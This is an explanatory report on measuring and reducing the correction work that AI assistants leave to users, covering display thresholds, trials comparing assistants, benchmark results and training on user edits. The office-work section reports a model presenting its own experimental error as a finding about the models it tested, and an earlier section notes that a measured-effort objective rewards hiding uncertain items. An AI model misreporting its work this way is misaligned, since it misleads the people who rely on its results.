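The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. Suppose the assistant is overconfident, and only 15% of the items it rates at 30% are right. It will show those items, and the user will spend an average of 4.7 seconds on each, compared with 2.9 seconds if the assistant withheld them.

Probabilities are calibrated if about 30% of the items rated at 30% are right, and likewise for every other rating. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains that calibrated probabilities let a designer calculate a new threshold whenever the consequences of errors change. An assistant whose threshold never changes only has to put each item on the correct side of it. An action-item tool for people who type, dictate or look things up at different speeds needs several thresholds, so its probabilities have to be accurate over a wide range.

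If the probabilities are inaccurate but the ranking is good, designers can find the threshold by trial. Elkan recommends this for naive Bayes classifiers, a simple type whose probabilities tend to be too close to 0 or 1. The designer takes meetings for which someone has checked the candidates carefully, calculates the total correction effort at each possible threshold, and picks the threshold with the lowest total. That threshold applies to similar meetings and to users whose corrections take similar effort.

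The checkers also have to decide what counts as right. *How Well Can AI Generate Backlogs from App Mockups?* (2026) compared AI-generated lists of software development work with lists written by people. In one group of projects, the teams kept 20% to 26% of the tasks that the comparison had scored as false positives, some after changes, while teams in the other group kept 7% to 14%. Some of the extra entries were useful because the AI had split one broad human-written entry into several specific ones. An assistant whose probabilities come from matching a reference list will therefore underestimate how many of its items users would accept, and will show too few. For the threshold, p should be the probability that a careful user would keep the item.

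### When users overlook errors

So far, the user has noticed every error. To drop that assumption, suppose users notice 90% of wrong items and 30% of missing ones, and let L be the later harm of an error that nobody notices, expressed in seconds. The costs of a wrong item and a missing item are then:

D = 0.9d + 0.1L

A = 0.3a + 0.7L

The threshold becomes (r + D) ÷ (A + D). The noticing rates are invented for illustration, because the evidence is mixed on whether people overlook missing items more often than wrong ones.

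A stopwatch doesn't record L. If the designer ignores it, D is 1.2 seconds and A is 5.8, so the threshold rises from 0.24 to 0.69. The assistant would list only five of the ten candidates in the first example:

| | Five items | Nine items |
|---|---|---|
| Measured effort | 27.9 s | 36.9 s |
| Errors nobody notices | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Full cost if L = 60 s | 97.8 s | 61.2 s |

The shorter list reduces measured correction time by 9 seconds but leaves nearly three times as many errors unnoticed. Using measured effort as the objective therefore rewards an assistant for leaving uncertain items off the list.

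With L at 60 seconds, roughly the time it takes to write a message asking what happened to the budget, the threshold falls to 0.20. It reaches the original 0.24 when L is about 34 seconds. The original threshold can therefore be about right even when its assumption that users notice everything is badly wrong, though only by coincidence. Other noticing rates lead to quite different thresholds:

| Wrong / missing items noticed | L = 0 | L = 10 s | L = 60 s | L = 600 s |
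|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 100% | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 90% / 30% | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 60% / 60% | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 30% / 30% | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 50% / 80% | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

More harm from unnoticed errors doesn't always mean the assistant should show more items. When L is very large, the time spent on corrections hardly matters, and the threshold depends on which kind of error users overlook more often. If they overlook both kinds equally often, the threshold approaches 0.50. If they overlook wrong items more often, as in the last row, it rises above 0.50.

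The two kinds of error may also do different amounts of harm. Keep the noticing rates at 90% and 30%, and suppose that an unnoticed missing item wastes 60 seconds but an unnoticed wrong one wastes 600, because a colleague starts work on it. The threshold then rises from 0.20 to 0.59. To tell which of these lists is best, a designer needs measured noticing rates for both kinds of error and at least a rough estimate of the harm, as well as measured correction times.

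### Evidence from a scheduling assistant

*Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) compared two versions of an email program that were equally accurate but made different kinds of error. The program highlighted sentences that looked like meeting requests, and users could click a highlight to put the meeting in their calendar. They could ignore a false highlight, but if the program missed a request, they had to spot it and enter the date and time themselves. Each of the 325 participants in the final analysis handled 20 emails with one of the two versions.

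| | High recall | High precision |
|---|---|---|
| Requests highlighted | 5 | 5 |
| Other emails correctly left alone | 5 | 5 |
| False highlights | 8 | 2 |
| Missed requests | 2 | 8 |
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy as users perceived it (0 to 10) | 7.09 | 5.75 |
| Acceptance (1 to 7) | 5.65 | 5.12 |

Both versions were correct on about half of the emails, yet users thought the high-recall version was considerably more accurate and were more willing to use it. The researchers had expected the opposite, in line with a common belief among designers that false alarms annoy people more than omissions do. They suggest that users preferred the high-recall version because its errors were easier to recover from.

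This fits the threshold rule, but the experiment is not a clean test of it. The researchers compared ratings of the two versions but did not report how long people took with each. Judging by the counts in the table, the high-recall group had 7 real requests among its 20 emails and the high-precision group had 13. The second group therefore had more meetings to schedule, which may have lowered its ratings whatever the assistant did. Participants in both groups were paid volunteers working through somebody else's old emails, so a missed meeting had no consequences for them. Kocielnik and colleagues themselves advise designers of high-stakes systems to consider the severity of errors before the workload.

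### The same classifier with different consequences

People's preferences also depend on what a system does with its output. In *How Good is 85%?* (2015), Kay, Patel and Kientz asked people how acceptable they would find various systems at 16 combinations of precision and recall. One system was a home alarm that recognises members of the household. When a stranger came in, one version texted the owner and another called the police.

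The researchers used the answers to estimate a weight between 0, where people care only about recall, and 1, where they care only about precision. The weight was 0.42 for the text message and 0.53 for the police. The 24 people who compared the two versions were more willing to put up with false alarms when a false alarm meant only reading a message. This difference is fairly well supported, but the figure for the police is too uncertain to show that people valued precision above recall.

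An action-item assistant can have a similar range of consequences. Showing the user a draft to review is like sending the text message. Assigning tasks to colleagues without a review is closer to having the alarm call the police, so it needs a higher threshold even if the assistant finds the items in the same way.

Kay and colleagues recommend using this kind of survey before building a product to choose what its classifier should optimise. They also question the routine use of F1 for systems whose errors users see. But hypothetical answers are only a rough guide. In a second survey, about weather forecasts, people were less sensitive to accuracy in the services they used than in imagined ones.

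### Pricing each prediction by the action it triggers

Image annotation offers a more direct comparison between F1 and effort. Annotators outline every object in a picture and label it, for example as a truck or a particular type of cell. Islam and Miller (2026), in *Adapting Frozen Promptable Segmenters to User-Defined Taxonomies via Few-Shot Proposal Learning*, built a tool that proposes outlines and labels, and scored it by what an annotator would have to do next: accept a proposal, refine its outline, relabel it, delete it, or draw an object the tool had missed.

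Islam and Miller took the time for each action from published studies. In one, checking a box around an object took 1.6 seconds and drawing one took 26 to 42. In another, checking took 3.5 seconds and drawing took 7.4. They count deletion as part of the check, so the threshold for showing a proposal is the checking time divided by the drawing time. It is between 0.04 and 0.06 with the first set of times and 0.47 with the second. For essentially the same task, a tool should show a proposal with a 10% chance of being right under the first set of times but hide one with a 40% chance under the second.

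On a set of indoor photographs, the system with the better F1 took more effort to correct. SAM 3, a general-purpose model prompted with the names of the objects, scored 0.313, while the researchers' own classifier scored 0.077. SAM 3 also left fewer objects to draw by hand, 46% compared with 76%. But its total effort was 94.7% of that of drawing everything by hand, compared with 89.9% for the classifier, because the extra effort of checking and fixing its proposals was greater than the drawing effort it saved relative to the classifier. These figures assume that a check takes a tenth as much effort as a drawing and a refinement takes half as much. They also come from a simulated annotator that finds every error, so they don't account for tiredness or missed mistakes.

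Islam and Miller also explain how to make F1 better reflect correction effort. A weighted version, F-beta, counts a missing item β² times as heavily as a wrong one (β is 1 in ordinary F1), so β² should equal the extra effort a missing item causes divided by the extra effort a wrong one causes. For action items, a missing item adds 15.7 seconds and a wrong one adds 4.9, which makes β about 1.8. In the first example, this F-beta has a threshold of 0.21 and selects the same nine items as the effort rule. But the threshold still depends on the other candidates, so F-beta would again show all ten candidates in the example where each has a 10% chance.

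A safer option is to add up the user's effort directly. Islam and Miller's tool can set a separate threshold for each type of object by finding the one that requires the least effort on images the annotator has already labelled. Because it can also choose to show no proposals of that type, the tool never requires more effort on those images than drawing by hand. On new images, this held in 221 of 231 tests. The other ten all used ten or fewer labelled images, and the worst required 8% more effort than drawing by hand. An action-item assistant could likewise have separate thresholds for firm promises and vague offers, and stop listing vague offers for a user who nearly always deletes them.

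### When a shorter list saves time

The examples with low thresholds all involve items that people can check quickly. If the user wasn't at the meeting and needs 15 seconds to check each item against the transcript, the threshold is 16.3 ÷ 20.6, or 0.79, which is higher than any F1 threshold could be. The assistant should list only four of the ten candidates. This calculation assumes that the user notices the missing items, which is unlikely for someone who wasn't there. If nobody else will notice them either, the calculation should include the harm they cause later, which may justify a longer list despite the slow checking.

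Reading times are also easy to underestimate, because people sometimes accept something before they finish checking it. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022) studied programmers using GitHub Copilot. When they checked a suggestion before accepting it, the check took 3.96 seconds on average, but 19% of the time they went back to it afterwards. Including that later work raised the average to 7.03 seconds. If an action item took 7 seconds to judge instead of 3.6, its threshold would rise from 0.24 to 0.40.

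Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, applied a similar rule to code:

show the suggestion if the chance of acceptance > (checking time + waiting time) ÷ (time to write the code − time to edit the suggestion)

A programmer rejects a suggestion by typing on, so nothing has to be deleted. The researchers couldn't use the full formula, because their best model explained only 13% of the variation in checking time. Their method instead estimates the chance that a programmer will accept a suggestion and hides it if that chance is below a fixed level. In the logs of 535 programmers, this method could have hidden a quarter of the suggestions, and programmers would have rejected 95% of the hidden ones. The result comes from replaying old logs, so it doesn't show how much time programmers would have saved.

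The person's current activity also matters. In an earlier study of 21 programmers, Mozannar and colleagues asked participants to label what they were doing throughout a recorded session, such as thinking or looking something up. A model predicted acceptance correctly 84% of the time with these labels, compared with 62% without them. Ordinary logs don't contain such labels, so an assistant usually has much less information for deciding when to show items.

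Interruptions also take up the user's time. Suppose the assistant shows each action item in a pop-up during the meeting, and the user needs 10 seconds to get back to the conversation, whether the item is right or wrong. This raises the threshold to 14.9 ÷ 20.6, or 0.72. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study from 2026, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record for another purpose. Hiding alerts can also create work. One participant complained of needing six clicks to find a single answer that no alert had supplied. Waiting for a better moment may therefore help more than raising the threshold. Action items can nearly always wait until the meeting is over, when the user can read them all together.

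### Asking about doubtful items

The assistant can also ask the user about an item instead of adding it to the list or leaving it out. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an early system that did this. LookOut read incoming emails and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. If the probability was high, it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. If it was low, it did nothing, and in between it asked the user. Horvitz derived the two thresholds from the value of each outcome. The threshold for acting is higher when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted calendar is then more disruptive. It is lower when the user is in a hurry and would lose more by doing the job unaided.

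For action items, the assistant could put doubtful candidates below the list under the heading "Should these be added?", with a button beside each. Suppose pressing the button takes 1.3 seconds, the same as deleting an item:

- Listing the item costs r + (1 − p) × 1.3.
- Asking about it costs r + p × 1.3.
- Leaving it out costs p × 19.3.

Listing an item takes the least time on average when its probability of being right is above 0.50, asking about it when the probability is between 0.20 and 0.50, and leaving it out when the probability is below 0.20. In the first example, the assistant would list six items, ask about three and drop one. This takes 37.3 seconds, only 1.4 less than listing all nine. The greater advantage is that a doubtful item goes out to the team only if the user deliberately adds it. But a user who ignores the questions will lose some right items, so the method suits cases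 where an unnoticed wrong item does more harm than an unnoticed missing one.

Users can also choose the threshold. LookOut allowed this, and Kocielnik and colleagues tested a slider running from fewer to more detections. In a separate study of first impressions, 87% of people who saw the slider moved it. In the main experiment, acceptance of the high-precision version fell by 0.81 points after use among people who had no preparation, but by only 0.17 among those who had first seen the slider. These groups had 23 and 18 people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Users also can't take into account missing items they never noticed when they set the slider, so some will probably choose too short a list.

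### Long lists and tired reviewers

The rule assumes that each item takes its own amount of effort and that the total is the sum of these amounts. This is reasonable for a list of six or nine items, but less so for a list of forty, because people may check each item less carefully as the list grows. If they do, each added item makes them more likely to miss errors elsewhere on the list.

The closest evidence comes from hospital software that warns staff about drug interactions and overdue tests. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) suggest that clinicians may override so many warnings because they are overloaded by the amount of work and the effort of telling useful alerts from useless ones, or because they are desensitised by seeing the same alert repeatedly. Similarly, a user might be overloaded by a single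 long list of action items, or might start skimming after weeks of lists full of obvious mistakes.

*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes a study of British hospitals by Slight and colleagues. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts in a shift reported a greater loss of vigilance than those who received fewer than 10, and overrode more alerts. Some of the data was self-reported, and the study compared different nurses at a single time, so busier wards may explain some of the difference. Overriding an alert can also be the right decision. The finding makes it plausible that long lists reduce attention, but it doesn't provide a number to use in a formula for action items.

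An invented example shows how much such an effect could matter. Suppose the ten candidates are the same as before, L is 60 seconds, and users notice 30% of missing items. Suppose also that users catch 90% of wrong items on lists of up to six items, and that this rate falls by five percentage points with each additional item.

| Items shown | Wrong items caught | Full cost with a falling catch rate | Full cost if the rate stays at 90% |
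|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 90% | 81.1 s | 81.1 s |
| 7 | 85% | 75.5 s | 69.9 s |
| 8 | 80% | 79.4 s | 64.2 s |
| 9 | 75% | 90.7 s | 61.2 s |
| 10 | 70% | 116.4 s | 66.5 s |

The best list now has seven items instead of nine. At a constant catch rate, including the ninth item saves 3 seconds. With the falling rate, it adds 11 seconds, mainly because the user becomes more likely to overlook the other wrong items. No fixed threshold accounts for this effect, so the assistant should sort the candidates by probability, estimate the user's total time for every possible list length, and choose the length with the lowest total.

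Correction effort can fail to add up across items in other ways too. Two candidates may describe the same promise in different words, so only one belongs on the list. If the assistant shows both, the user always has to delete one, even if each looks likely by itself, so the assistant should merge duplicates before it applies a threshold. Items that are close together in the transcript can also take less effort to check, because the user can check several by reading one passage.

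Designers can measure the effect of list length by planting the same errors in lists of different lengths and comparing catch rates. They should vary the number of wrong items separately from the total number of items. Otherwise, they can't tell whether users miss more errors because there is more to read or because a poor list has made them stop reading carefully. Recording where each planted error appears on the list also helps, because if catch rates fall only towards the end, putting the doubtful items first may work better than leaving them out.

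## Comparing assistants by the work they leave

The show threshold helps a designer adjust one assistant. Someone choosing between two assistants, or deciding whether to use one at all, needs to know how long a whole task takes with each, including time spent on failed attempts. The fairest way to measure this is a randomised trial in which people do real tasks to the same standard, with and without the assistants.

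### Setting up the trial

The tasks should come from work that people have to do anyway. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* proposes picking tasks that people do regularly, seeing how well AI does them, and repeating the test as AI improves. For example, a consultancy could list its next few hundred client meetings that each need a page of minutes with decisions and action items, and estimate how long each page would take to write without an assistant. It should do both before anyone knows which meetings will get an assistant, because people might otherwise save the easy ones for the assistant.

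Researchers then randomly assign each meeting to one of three conditions: no assistant, assistant A or assistant B. They randomize within groups of meetings of similar estimated length so that no condition gets most of the long ones. Each editor works in all three conditions because editors differ so much in speed. Each meeting stays in its assigned condition, so if an editor gives up on assistant B and writes the minutes by hand, all the time spent counts towards B. Dropping such cases would remove the assistant's worst failures from the comparison.

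Timing starts when the person begins the task and stops when they have a result they would send. It includes the time they spend writing prompts, waiting, reading drafts, checking the transcript, making corrections and working on drafts they throw away. A log that starts when the user opens the final draft leaves out much of this time. Recording prompting, waiting, reviewing and fixing separately helps explain the total, but the total is more reliable than the separate times because people often fix errors while they are still reading.

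Before the trial, the consultancy also writes down what acceptable minutes must contain, such as every decision and every promise with a name and a date. Judges who don't know how each set of minutes was produced check it against the transcript. Without these checks, the fastest assistant might be the one whose users stop checking soonest, like the physicians who sent faulty drafts unedited. If the judges send minutes back, the repair time counts toward the total. The judges also record any remaining error so that the full cost can include its later harm.

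Judges may recognise AI writing by its style. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes several studies in which people judged whether a human or an AI had written a reply to a patient. Accuracy ranged from 24% among patients to 73% among clinicians. Putting all the meeting minutes into one template makes the source harder to recognise, and asking the judges to guess the source shows whether the template hid it.

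The number of tasks a trial needs depends on how large a difference it has to detect. Suppose times for similar tasks typically vary by a factor of about 1.8 in either direction. The trial then needs roughly 113 tasks per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in time, but only about 12 to detect a 50% reduction. A small pilot can therefore identify a very good assistant, but it can't rank two that are nearly equal.

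### When an assistant saves time

An assistant saves time on a task if:

prompting + waiting + reviewing + fixing < doing the task from scratch

Suppose meeting minutes take 40 minutes to write by hand. With assistant B, the user spends 3 minutes on the prompt, 2 waiting, 8 reviewing the draft and 10 fixing it. The total is 23 minutes, a saving of 17.

Some drafts are too poor to fix, however, and the user finds this out only after reviewing them. The user has then spent 13 minutes on the attempt and still needs 40 to write the minutes by hand. If p is the chance that a draft is worth fixing, the average time for someone who always tries the assistant first is:

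average time = prompting + waiting + reviewing + p × fixing + (1 − p) × doing the task from scratch

With p at 0.7, this is 13 + 7 + 12, or 32 minutes. The assistant still saves time, but only 20%. A log that includes only the drafts people kept would show a saving of 42.5%.

Averaging logarithms suits comparisons between editors, but it understates the time that discarded attempts add. In this example, seven tasks in ten take 23 minutes and three take 53, so the ordinary average is 32 minutes. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 29.5. A company that pays for every hour should also look at the ordinary average.

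Rearranging the formula gives the lowest p at which trying the assistant is worthwhile:

try the assistant if p > (prompting + waiting + reviewing) ÷ (doing the task from scratch − fixing)

This is the earlier rule for showing code suggestions, applied to a whole task and with prompting time included. For assistant B, the threshold is 13 ÷ 30, or 0.43. The same rule applies to a second attempt after a bad draft, when the chance of success is usually lower because the tasks that fail tend to be the hard ones. If the chance has fallen to 0.3, writing the meeting minutes by hand is the better choice. But if a short follow-up request and a quick look at the new draft take only 6 minutes in total, the threshold drops to 0.20 and another attempt is worthwhile.

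The assistant that fails less often doesn't always leave less work. In this invented comparison, assistant A writes longer drafts that seldom need replacing:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting and waiting | 5 min | 5 min |
| Reviewing a draft | 12 min | 8 min |
| Fixing a usable draft | 15 min | 10 min |
| Drafts worth fixing | 90% | 70% |
| Average time per task | 34.5 min | 32.0 min |

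B fails three times as often as A but takes less time on average. Its advantage grows if its failures are obvious. If a user can reject a hopeless draft in 2 minutes instead of 8, B's average falls to 30.2 minutes.

How to count waiting time depends on what the user can do in the meantime. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model takes roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations of OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with about 75 for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A user who has to watch the screen throughout saves no time on a task they could do themselves in 40 minutes, while one who works on something else loses only the time it takes to switch back. A trial should therefore report both the user's working time and the time until the result is ready.

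### Tests and human review of code

For software, METR's 2025 comparison of automated tests with human review gives two of the numbers in the break-even condition. The original developers took 1.3 hours per task on average. METR's estimate of 26 minutes of repair covered only the four submissions that had passed the tests, and the average across all 15 that its staff reviewed was 42 minutes. With a 42-minute repair, the agent saves time on an average task only if prompting, waiting and reviewing take less than 36 minutes in total. They may, but METR didn't time a developer doing the whole job with the agent.

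The reviewers also recorded what was wrong with each submission:

| Problem | Failed the tests (11) | Passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or poor | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests made a large difference to the first row and little to the others. Four submissions are too few for precise percentages, but a test that checks only whether code works doesn't measure how much documentation a developer still has to write. Every submission had at least three of the five problems. Each problem might be quick to fix alone, but someone had to fix all the problems in a submission before the project could accept it.

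METR's 2026 follow-up was larger and closer to the blinded procedure above. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI submissions without knowing where they came from. The maintainers approved 68% of 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68% to correct for their strictness. A model whose code they approved 34% of the time, for example, gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were still about 24 percentage points below the models' scores on the automated tests.

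An approval rate is a crude measure of correction effort, because it counts a rejection for a misplaced comment the same as one for a broken function. The maintainers rated the human solutions as about 90% of the way to acceptable on average, even though they turned down nearly a third of them. Approval rates can also hide progress. Claude 4 Opus was approved hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were only matters of code quality, whereas the older model's code had failed the tests. Tidying working code probably takes less time than finding out why code doesn't work, so the newer model may have left less work.

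Each model had only one attempt and received no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults, and suggests measuring how long people and agents take to reach a finished solution. Its 2025 trial had already compared how long experienced developers took with and without AI. They were slower with AI, and METR thinks one likely reason is the work of repairing code that already passes tests.

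Such trials may become harder to run because developers who now depend on AI may not want to do half of their tasks without it. If they leave out the tasks on which AI would help most, the trial will underestimate how much AI helps.

### Automatic scores and judged effort

Timing people on every new version of a model is impractical for most developers, so they rely on automatic scores between trials. *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value of AI-Pair Programmers* (Dibia, Fourney and colleagues, 2022) tested which of these scores agree with programmers' judgements of effort. Professional programmers saw short Python functions written by five early code models, each next to a correct solution. They rated whether the two did the same thing, how useful the AI's version would be as a starting point, and how much effort it would take to correct. The analysis covers 46 people and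 290 functions.

Usefulness correlated at 0.94 with low effort and 0.87 with correctness. Of the functions that failed their tests, the programmers considered 42% at least somewhat useful. One such function was meant to check whether two words are anagrams. It compared their lengths and checked that every letter of the first word occurred in the second, so it would wrongly accept "aab" and "abb". The function scores zero on the tests, but a programmer who sees the problem can fix it in a line or two.

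| Automatic score | Correlation with low judged effort |
|---|---|
| Passing the tests | 0.62 |
| Similarity in characters to the correct solution | 0.51 |
| BLEU, which counts shared words and phrases | 0.39 |
| Tests and similarity combined | 0.72 |

Dibia and colleagues expected character similarity to do better than the tests, since it comes closer to counting edits. It did worse, perhaps because it measures the distance to somebody else's solution, and a programmer has no reason to rewrite code that works differently but correctly. The combined score avoids this problem:

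combined score = the smaller of 1 and (test result + similarity)

The test result is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so a function that passes scores 1 however it is written. A function that fails still gets partial credit for being close to the solution.

Nobody in this study corrected any code, so these are correlations with expected effort. Each programmer also rated usefulness and effort one after the other, which probably made the two ratings more alike. The researchers chose many functions on which tests and similarity disagreed, so the correlations could be different for ordinary code. The functions were also much smaller than the changes agents now make to whole projects, where reading the code may take longer than editing it. The combined score is worth testing against real correction times if a developer wants to use it, but the 0.72 figure is not evidence about current models.

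### Office work

Many office tasks have no tests to pass, so researchers ask people to compare or grade the results. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark includes tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. In one task, the model writes a report for a police chief on buying new rifles. Judges compare the models' work with that of human professionals.

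The share of comparisons a model wins is a rough guide to p in the try-first formula. It may be too low, because a report can be worse than an expert's and still be worth fixing. It also doesn't measure how long the police department would need to check whether a report is good enough. To estimate the saving, an analyst has to add that review time to every task, and the time for fixing or rewriting to the tasks where the report isn't good enough.

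Epoch AI graded models on its own work, using the standards it sets for employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks in the first round, in October, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They stress that this is still a failure, because someone has to evaluate the output and fix each mistake.

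An assistant that meets 65% of the requirements can leave more or less than 35% of the work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Correcting the limit means changing one number, but somebody also has to notice the problem, run the experiment again and rewrite the conclusion. An edit count would miss most of that work, and if nobody noticed the problem, Epoch might publish a false result.

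An assistant can also get a good partial score while fully completing hardly any tasks. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks based on long projects with thousands of emails, transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the requirements than any other model, but met all of them on only 3% of tasks. On the rest, its user would have to find which requirements it had missed.

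Epoch's second round, in November, included newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard. The results also show that a general benchmark can rank models differently from graded work. Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief*, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it. On Epoch's tasks, however, Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, so GPT-6.2 Astra left nearly twice as many requirements unmet (35% compared with about 18%).

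The mismatch was reversed in October, when GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index and Fable 5.1 ranked below it, but the two had the same average on Epoch's tasks. Unmet requirements are a closer measure of correction effort than a benchmark index, but they don't measure how long corrections take. If the requirements Fable 5.2 missed were the hardest to fix, the difference in correction time could be smaller than these figures suggest.

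### Messages to patients

Hospitals have compared work with and without AI drafts in daily use. Their software drafts a reply to a patient's message, and the clinician starts from either the draft or a blank page. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered 35 studies of such drafts. In real use, clinicians started from relatively few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. The time savings were inconsistent.

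The review by Hu and colleagues describes two of the trials in more detail. In one, some physicians received drafts immediately, others received them later, and a third group had none. Across 10,679 replies, physicians with drafts spent significantly longer reading, took about as long to reply as those without, and sent longer messages. In the other, 162 clinicians had access to drafts and used 20% of them on average. Their reading, writing and reply times didn't change, but they reported a lower workload and less exhaustion. The drafts may have reduced mental strain without saving time, a benefit that time measurements alone wouldn't show.

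Discarded drafts help explain why the savings are so small. If a clinician reads every draft for 10 seconds and uses one in five, each draft they use has to save 50 seconds to make up for the reading. Low use also makes a saving hard to detect. If the used drafts cut writing time by 30% and the others have no effect, average writing time falls by only 6%, before counting the time spent reading drafts.

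In another hospital study, clinicians used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. The drafts may still have been good, since clinicians may have edited them to add personal details. But sending more drafts unedited would not necessarily be an improvement, because in a simulated study of cancer patients' messages, about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. All seven studies in live hospital systems that Hu and colleagues found used GPT-4, so drafts from current models may need fewer corrections.

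### Clinical notes

Software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note replaces a longer piece of writing, so it can save more time. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) found few studies that measured editing time. In simulations, clinicians took a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. In a separate comparison of products, a draft took about a minute to appear after a 15-minute consultation. The two figures add up to about 5.5 minutes, so a clinician who waits for the draft saves time only if writing the note without the software would take longer than that. The threshold falls to 4.5 minutes for a clinician who sees the next patient in the meantime. Neither threshold includes the time taken by the four to seven steps needed to sign in and start the software.

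The results from real clinics are mixed. Most studies found that clinicians spent less time on notes after they began using the software, but most had no control group. One trial compared two commercial products with usual care and found modest changes. Only one of the products did better than usual care, so a buyer can't assume that a saving from one product applies to another. When several products drafted notes from the same consultation, only 35.8% of the statements were consistent between them.

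Many of these studies measured time using the hospital's record system. Most of the products in the comparison required users to copy the note into that system by hand. If clinicians first edit a draft in the product's own window, the hospital's log will omit that work, and the study will overstate the time saved. Researchers should record time in both programs.

Reducing editing time is not an improvement if clinicians stop checking the notes. O'Kane and colleagues cite evidence that human review of speech-recognition notes reduced the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A comparison of two products therefore has to report the errors left in the signed notes as well as the editing time.

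### How quickly the figures date

A new model can change the result of a break-even calculation within months. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, and judges decide whether the work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a best success rate of 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5% when the benchmark came out. If a project would take a person 10 hours and a failed attempt is useless, trying the agent first is worthwhile only if prompting, waiting and reviewing take less than 15 minutes in total at the 2.5% rate, or less than about 95 minutes at 15.8%.

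Test sets change too. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from its October set because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch had partly automated that step in its daily work. Removing solved tasks keeps a test useful for comparing new models, but the average for the remaining tasks then understates how much work AI can do. A company that wants to track its own savings should keep the solved tasks in the total.

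Users also change over time. In one of the studies of clinical notes, after-hours work on records rose when clinicians first got the software and fell by the end of the study. A week-long trial may mostly measure people learning to use a new tool.

A published saving therefore needs a date, the exact model version and some indication of the users' experience. Separate figures for prompting, waiting, reviewing, fixing and failure stay useful for longer than the total, because an analyst can replace the ones that have changed. If a new version of assistant B raised the share of usable drafts from 70% to 90% and nothing else changed, the average time to produce the minutes would fall from 32 minutes to 26. If every draft were perfect, it would fall to 13 minutes, 8 of them for reviewing. Users who noticed the improvement might skip the review and finish in 5 minutes, and then only the judges'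 checks would show whether errors were still getting through.

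## Training an assistant on people's corrections

Trials compare how much correcting different assistants leave to their users. The corrections can also be used to train an assistant to leave less, because each one pairs a draft with a version the user preferred. Most human feedback for training language models comes from paid annotators who compare answers. Users need the corrected draft, so they have a reason to correct it properly.

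### The learning problem

Researchers describe learning from edits as a series of rounds, each with four steps:

1. The user and their software supply a context x, such as a request and a meeting transcript.
2. The assistant writes a response y.
3. The user edits it into y′. If they change nothing, y′ is the same as y.
4. The software records a cost, c = edit distance(y, y′).

The aim is to make the total cost over all T rounds as low as possible:

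total cost = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T

Edit distance stands in for correction effort, although it is a poor substitute for time. The method also works with other measures that a program can compute from the two texts, so a developer could make a changed date count more than a changed comma.

### Three signals in one edit

Suppose a user asks for an email to Marta about the budget, based on a meeting transcript.

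- The assistant's draft (y) is "Dear Marta, I hope this email finds you well. I will send the new budget on Thursday."
- The user's version (y′) is "Hi Marta, I will send the revised budget on Friday."

The user has deleted seven words and replaced three, so c is 10. Developers can use this edit in three ways.

They can treat the user's version as an example to imitate. This is supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability that the assistant writes y′ when it sees x:

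loss = −log π(y′ | x)

Here π(y′ | x) is that probability, and training lowers the loss. The original draft plays no part.

They can also treat the edit as a comparison in which y′ beats y. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train on comparisons, raises the probability of the better text relative to the worse one:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y′ | x) ÷ π₀(y′ | x)) − log(π(y | x) ÷ π₀(y | x))])

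π₀ is the assistant before training, β is a constant, and σ turns any number into a probability. Before training, both ratios are 1, so σ gives 0.5, as if the two emails were equally good. If training doubles the probability of the user's version and halves that of the draft, σ rises to 0.67 with β at 0.5.

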